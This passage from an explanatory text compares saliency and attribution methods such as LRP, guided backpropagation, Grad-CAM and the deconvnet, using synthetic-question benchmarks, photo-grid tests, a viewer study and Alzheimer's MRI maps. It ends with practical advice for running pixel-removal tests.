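| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

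The last column helps distinguish two kinds of error. When LRP missed the target, most of its relevance was on another object. The deconvnet put 71% of its total on the empty background, which contains no information about the answer.

Arras and colleagues list no max-pooling layers for their network, so the deconvnet had no switches. Its score is therefore little evidence of how good its maps are for the max-pooling networks it was designed for.

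Arras and colleagues also tuned every method on the same questions they used to report its scores, choosing the best variant and the best way of combining the three colour values. For the deconvnet, they modified only the rectifiers in the convolutional layers, because modifying all of them gave an accuracy near zero. Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher when they modified all the rectifiers. The scores therefore show each method's best performance on this task, and someone without a known answer couldn't tune a method this way. LRP's performance in particular varied widely between variants, and the epsilon rule did very poorly when they used it in every layer.

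A network may use pixels outside the object a question is about. For instance, it could judge an object's shape from its shadow. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP's score rose slightly to 0.87, guided backpropagation's to 0.64 and the deconvnet's to 0.24, so shadows don't explain the differences between the methods. Object size had a larger effect, and for large objects the gradient scored 0.82, overtaking guided backpropagation at 0.76, while LRP scored highest at 0.91.

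Samek took part in this test too, so it isn't fully independent evidence for LRP.

### Grids of several photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use real photographs instead. They put four into a 2 × 2 grid and explain the class of one of them. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the right cell:

*L*ᵢ = *A*⁺(cell *i*) / *A*⁺(whole grid),

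where *A*⁺ is the sum of the positive values. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25. They use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on their own.

This is a strict test of class sensitivity. If a method returns the same map for all four classes, its four scores are shares of the same total, so they add up to 1 and average 0.25, no matter how well the map outlines the objects. For example, a map with positive values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the four cells scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

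A low score doesn't always mean the map is wrong. When a grid contained two breeds of dog, the second dog also affected the score for the first dog's breed, so a map that highlighted both dogs would be correct. To rule this out, Rao and colleagues also ran the photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each cell its own classifier. In this version, called DiFull, the other cells can't influence the class score, so any nonzero value the map assigns to them is an error. They put the same class in two cells to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a second butterfly that couldn't affect the score.

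The gradient, the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and LRP send a signal all the way back to the pixels. In DiFull, that signal has no path to the disconnected cells, so these methods should return zero there and score perfectly. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a method can tell classes apart when the cells are connected.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended their earlier evaluation to LRP and to deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. LRP could outperform all the other methods, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and the result depended on the architecture. This fits the CLEVR-XAI results, where LRP performed much better with its best settings than with its worst.

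Rao and colleagues also found that some differences between methods come from the layer at which people apply them. Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolution, whereas guided backpropagation goes back to the pixels. When they compared methods at the same layer, some of the differences almost disappeared. Anyone comparing a Grad-CAM map with an LRP map should therefore include LRP relevance taken at the last convolutional layer.

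To inspect the maps by eye, they sort them by score and average them within groups, such as the best 2% and the worst 2%. This gives a fairer impression than a few chosen examples because it shows a method's typical failures as well as its successes.

### Whether viewers can tell which class a map explains

For their test with people, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes, made a map for one class, and asked 43 online workers which of the two it showed. The share of correct answers was:

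| | Alone | Multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 53% | 60% |
| Guided backpropagation | 44% | 61% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the workers learned almost nothing about the class from either inversion method alone. This agrees with the measurements of class sensitivity, including the deconvnet's small advantage over guided backpropagation. Even with the combined maps, the workers were wrong about four times in ten.

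The study measures whether a person can read the class from the map, not whether the network used the highlighted pixels. If a network recognised a boat by the water around it, a correct map would highlight the water, and viewers would find the class harder to name. A map of the boat would help them name the class but mislead them about the decision. Viewers' preferences are no more reliable. Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer maps averaged over noisy copies of the image because they look cleaner, yet under ROAR plain averaging did no better than ranking pixels at random.

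### Brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, researchers can compare a map with what they already know about a disease. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by their MRI scans. The network had four convolutional layers with max-pooling. It correctly classified 88% of the test scans, which came from 30 patients and 30 healthy people who were not in the training data.

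For each scan, the researchers explained the network's output for Alzheimer's with guided backpropagation and with LRP, for which they mostly used the equivalent of α = 1, β = 0. They then added up the values in each region of a brain atlas. Both methods mostly highlighted regions that the disease is known to affect, such as the hippocampus and the amygdala.

LRP gave much more relevance to patients' brains than to healthy ones, while the guided backpropagation maps were similar for both groups, and in some regions stronger for healthy people. Böhle and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP shows the evidence for the disease in a particular person, while guided backpropagation shows what the network is sensitive to.

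However, part of this contrast comes from how the maps are scaled. LRP starts with the network's output for Alzheimer's, which was usually between 0 and 0.5 for healthy people, and this rule conserves the total, so the map's values add up to that output. If the output is 0.9 for a patient and 0.1 for a healthy person, the patient's map adds up to nine times as much, even if both maps have the same pattern. Guided backpropagation doesn't scale its map this way.

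Where the backward pass starts may also explain why the guided maps were strongest for scans that the network classified wrongly. Böhle and colleagues attribute this to the network being easily swayed in these cases. But the network ends in a softmax, so if the backward pass starts at the probability *p*, the signal contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.05 at *p* = 0.95. Uncertain cases would then have stronger maps in every region, whatever the scan shows. Starting from the class score would remove this effect.

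A better test compares patients with each other. The hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and among patients whom the network classified correctly, LRP assigned more relevance to the hippocampus when it was smaller. The correlation between hippocampal volume and relevance was −0.56. For guided backpropagation it was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. LRP's correlation weakened to −0.36 as Böhle and colleagues gave more weight to negative contributions.

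This is some evidence that the LRP values reflect a real sign of the disease. But if a small hippocampus raises the network's output, it also raises the relevance of the whole brain. Dividing each map by its total before calculating the correlation would show whether relevance shifted to the hippocampus or grew everywhere. Applying LRP to the "healthy" output for the same scans would also help, since maps made with this LRP setting often barely change with the class.

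Checking a map against medical knowledge tests the network and the map together. If the map highlights an unexpected region, the method may be wrong, or the map may be correctly showing that the network uses a scanner artefact.

### Why the tests disagree

Guided backpropagation is the clearest example of a method whose results depend on the test. It did well on the synthetic questions and, in Gu and colleagues' experiment, found the most damaging single spot on VGG16. But under ROAR it mostly did worse than a random order, and viewers couldn't tell which class it explained. By contrast, Grad-CAM did well under weight randomisation and ROAR but had the lowest mass accuracy on the synthetic questions.

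Arras and colleagues suspect that ROAR and weight randomisation are too far removed from the original prediction, because both change the network. That objection doesn't make their own test more general. Each test has its own ways of passing a bad map and failing a good one:

| Test | How a poor map can pass | How a good map can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel removal | Its regions disturb the network because the damage looks strange | The network has other evidence to fall back on |
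| ROAR | It is smooth and covers the whole object | Other pixels contain the same information |
| Synthetic questions | It highlights the right object for any answer | The network used a shadow or the surroundings |
| Grid of photographs | The architecture keeps the signal in the right cell | Two classes share features |
| Viewers | It outlines an object that people recognise | The network relied on the background |

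Arras and colleagues also doubt Sixt and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation and LRP with α = 1, β = 0 lose the information from the later layers, since both methods did well on a 12-layer network. The two findings are compatible, because the question enters the network well before the last layers and affects which units are active. A map can therefore highlight the sphere the question is about even if the backward pass loses the difference between the answers "metal" and "rubber". Comparing the maps for these two answers to the same question would test this directly.

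Some of the disagreement arises because different procedures share a name or were tested on different networks. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the other forms of LRP in the pixel-removal test, but it failed on the synthetic questions when used throughout the network. The deconvnet came second in the pixel-removal test, which used networks with max-pooling, but next to last on the synthetic questions, which were tested without max-pooling. A ranking from one test therefore can't be applied to another network or set of rules.

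Anyone who wants to test a map of their own network can run the pixel-removal test in an afternoon, whereas ROAR needs many rounds of training. Several precautions make the result easier to trust:

- Include a random order and an edge detector. A method that doesn't beat both has not shown that it uses the network.
- Repeat the test with random values, the average colour and a blur as the replacement. If the order of the methods changes, the replacement is affecting the result.
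- Use blocks of the same size for all methods, and blur all the maps equally.
- Publish the whole curve. A single average can hide a map that is right about the first few regions and wrong about the rest.
- Also destroy the regions that the map ranks lowest. If the score falls just as fast, the ranking is uninformative.

To test a suspected cue, such as a watermark, it is better to replace the cue itself with plausible background. This changes the image less than a block of random pixels does, and the change in the class score shows directly whether the network relied on the cue.
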